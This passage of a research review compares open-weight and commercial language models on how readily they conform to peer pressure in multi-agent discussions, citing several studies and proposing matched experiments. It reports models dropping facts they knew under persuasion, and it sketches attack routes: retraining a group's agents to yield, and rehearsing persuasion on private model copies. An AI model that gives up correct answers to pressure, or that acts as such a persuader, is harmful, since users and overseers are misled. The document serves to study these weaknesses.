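YS found average conformity of 80% for the commercial models and 88% for the open ones, but without GPT-4o mini the commercial average is also 88%. The scoring may also create differences between models, because a program searched the messages for words such as "oppose", "concerns" and "harmful". A model that objects indirectly could therefore look more conformist than one that objects bluntly.

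The result from Huang and colleagues depends on how one classifies two other models. Tencent's Hy3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash both had rates of about 14%, but the paper doesn't give their release type, so the table omits them. If both counted as commercial, the commercial average would fall from 71% to 33%, below the open models' 46%. Each rate also comes from only 30 questions. With three persuaders and a larger sample, Gemini ended at 67% and the three open models ended between 66% and 74%.

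In the row from Ko and colleagues, open models are both the most and the least resistant. All the peers ran on the same model as the listener, so a strong model also faced strong arguments, which may be why the small Qwen model appears to resist best. The paper also reports a fairer comparison, in which GPT-4o ran the three of five peers that argued for a wrong answer. In that setup, GPT-4o lost 13% of its solo accuracy, Qwen2.5 14B 24%, Gemma 3 12B 32% and Qwen2.5 7B 35%.

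This is the best evidence for the claim in the five studies, but GPT-4o was also the most accurate of these four models when it answered alone. The two honest peers ran on the same model as the listener, so GPT-4o also got better help from its peers.

### Two kinds of model from one maker

OpenAI and Google both release open-weight and commercial models. Comparing models from the same company should remove some, but not all, of the differences in training methods.

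In the test by YS, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b conformed 5 percentage points more than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o conformed 23 points more than GPT-4o mini, which is also commercial. Among Google's models, the commercial one yielded more in some cases. In the discussions run by Huang and colleagues with one persuader, the commercial Gemini model ended on the false answer more often than the open-weight Gemma 4 (71% against 48%). With three persuaders, their rates were nearly equal.

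### Differences within each kind

Commercial models differ in how much disagreement it takes to make them yield. In the tests by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, GPT-4o mini yielded when 40–50% of its peers disagreed with it, while Gemini 1.5 Flash yielded at about 70% on the same questions. But GPT-4o mini conformed least of the eight models in the test by YS, so a model's susceptibility in one task can be a poor guide to its susceptibility in another.

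Newer commercial models also vary in how much they yield. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, when ten participants chose a word that the model already used frequently, the model's use of that word rose by 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All six models in the study were commercial, so it doesn't show how open-weight models of the same generation compare.

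The range among open-weight models is even wider. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to the majority was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for a Gemma model, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. The models answered different sets of questions, which may explain part of the difference.

Models from the same family can differ just as sharply. In the fruit vote by Bito et al., Llama 3.1 70B always followed its colleagues when the ballot was public, while the 8B version didn't respond.

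Models with equal knowledge also differ in how well they resist influence. In discussions run by Huang and colleagues, Hy3 gave up 25% of the facts it had known, while the equally knowledgeable gpt-oss-120b gave up 80%.

A model that conforms readily to a group can also resist influence from a dissenter. Kimi K2.7 conformed most in the test by YS, but a dissenter never set off a wave of open opposition among its agents, even after announcing that an anonymous poll had found 80% of the group opposed. Llama 3.3 70B conformed almost as much, but dissenters had much more effect on its agents. When the dissenter said that several people privately shared the concerns, the share of scenarios with a wave of opposition rose from 9% to 47%. Ranking these two models by "susceptibility" would require deciding which kind of influence matters.

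### Size, age, reasoning and the prompt

Several other characteristics affect how much a model yields, and some of them, such as size, tend to go with release type. Weng and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1. After six peers gave a wrong answer, the 8B model lost 35.3% of its right answers, the 70B model 9.2% and the 405B model 10.0%. In a comparison of a small open model with a large commercial one, this effect of size would look like an effect of release type. Larger models don't always yield less, though, as the fruit vote shows.

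The same study partly separates the effect of size from that of training. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are the same size, but the newer model lost 35.3% of its right answers, while the older one lost 61.1%. Weng and colleagues suggest that better training data and practice with longer texts may have helped. But when peers with a bad record gave the right answer, the newer model rejected it more often than the older one did, and losses rose from 70.7% to 91.2%, so the newer model wasn't simply better at judging its peers.

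Reasoning before answering may also help models resist peer pressure. Ko and colleagues had GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini answer questions about short passages after five GPT-4o peers had argued for a wrong answer. When the passage contained the right answer, o4-mini still gave it 58% of the time on questions about gender and 72% on questions about race, compared with 39% and 52% for GPT-4o. When the passage left the matter open, each model was right less than 30% of the time. Both models are commercial, so release type can't explain the differences of about 20 points. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the models also differ in age and training.

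Changing the wording of the prompt can reorder the models. When YS removed the lines about fitting in and about others' views, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, fell from 92% conformity to 52%, going from the second most conformist model to the least. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79% to 89%. The average gap between open and commercial models still grew, from 7 points to 14.

With only eight models, neither gap is strong evidence. Under either prompt, three models chosen at random from the eight would rank at least as low as the three commercial ones about one time in five.

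The choice of questions can also mislead. Many studies count only the questions a model answered correctly on its own, which leaves a weaker model with a smaller and probably easier set. Soffer and colleagues warn that a conformity rate near zero can mean that the model resisted or that it could barely do the task.

### How to isolate release type

Publishing a model's parameters doesn't change the answers it computes, so a commercial model would yield just as often in the same discussions if its maker released them. Release type can matter only through other factors that tend to accompany it, so researchers have to vary those factors separately.

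Researchers could measure the effect of added instructions and filters by running one open-weight model with and without the ones a typical commercial service uses. They could measure the effect of safety training by giving copies of one model different amounts of it and putting every copy through the same discussions. The persuaders should argue for false facts in some discussions and for harmful proposals in others, because guardrails might help only against harmful proposals.

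These experiments would test the proposed reasons, but a developer may just want to know whether the available open models yield more than the commercial ones. To find out, researchers could pair open models with commercial ones that have similar release dates and similar accuracy when working alone. Either both models in a pair should reason before answering, or neither should. Matching on size would be harder because many makers don't disclose it.

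Both models in each pair would read the same prewritten messages, so that a stronger model doesn't face stronger arguments. The main test would use only questions that both models reliably get right alone, and asking the same questions without a persuader would give a baseline. A second test would use questions that both models get wrong, with a persuader arguing for the right answer, to show whether a model that resists persuasion also rejects good corrections.

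Such a study would need many models, because extra discussions with the same few models don't show how other models behave. YS ran 800 discussions, but its sample for this question is eight models. If models vary as much as they did in YS, a study would need nearly 30 models of each kind to reliably detect a true gap of 7.5 points, though good matching would reduce that number.

### What still differs in practice

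Even if open-weight and commercial models yielded equally often, tests on open-weight models would be easier to repeat. A developer can keep a copy of an open-weight model and rerun a test on it years later. The maker of a commercial model can update or withdraw it, and earlier results may then no longer apply. The exact version of an open-weight model still matters, because people often run compressed copies to save memory. For example, Bito and colleagues used a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 70B, which may not behave exactly like the original.

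Open weights also let outsiders examine a model's internal activity. *Silent Dissent* uses this access to look for traces of an agent's original premise after it gives in to the majority. The trace was faintest in the Llama model, which also gave in most often, although the models in between didn't follow that pattern. If such traces prove reliable, a developer could use them to detect when an agent has reason to disagree, even if its messages don't mention it. Usually only the maker can do this with a commercial model.

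Retraining can make agents more or less likely to yield. In the DEBATE experiments, Llama 3.1 8B agents converged less after the model was trained on human conversations. An attacker with access to a group's model files could instead train the group's agents to give in.

Attackers can also rehearse unnoticed on a private copy of an open-weight model, and running the persuader on the same model as its targets may make it more effective. In tests by Ko and colleagues, three misleading peers cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 44% from its solo level when they also ran on Gemma 3 12B, and by 32% when they ran on GPT-4o. An attacker can rent a commercial model for the same purpose, but its maker can watch for such use and close the account. If the maker finds a way to make the model more resistant, it can update the service for every customer at once, whereas people who have downloaded an open-weight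 model have to install the new version themselves.
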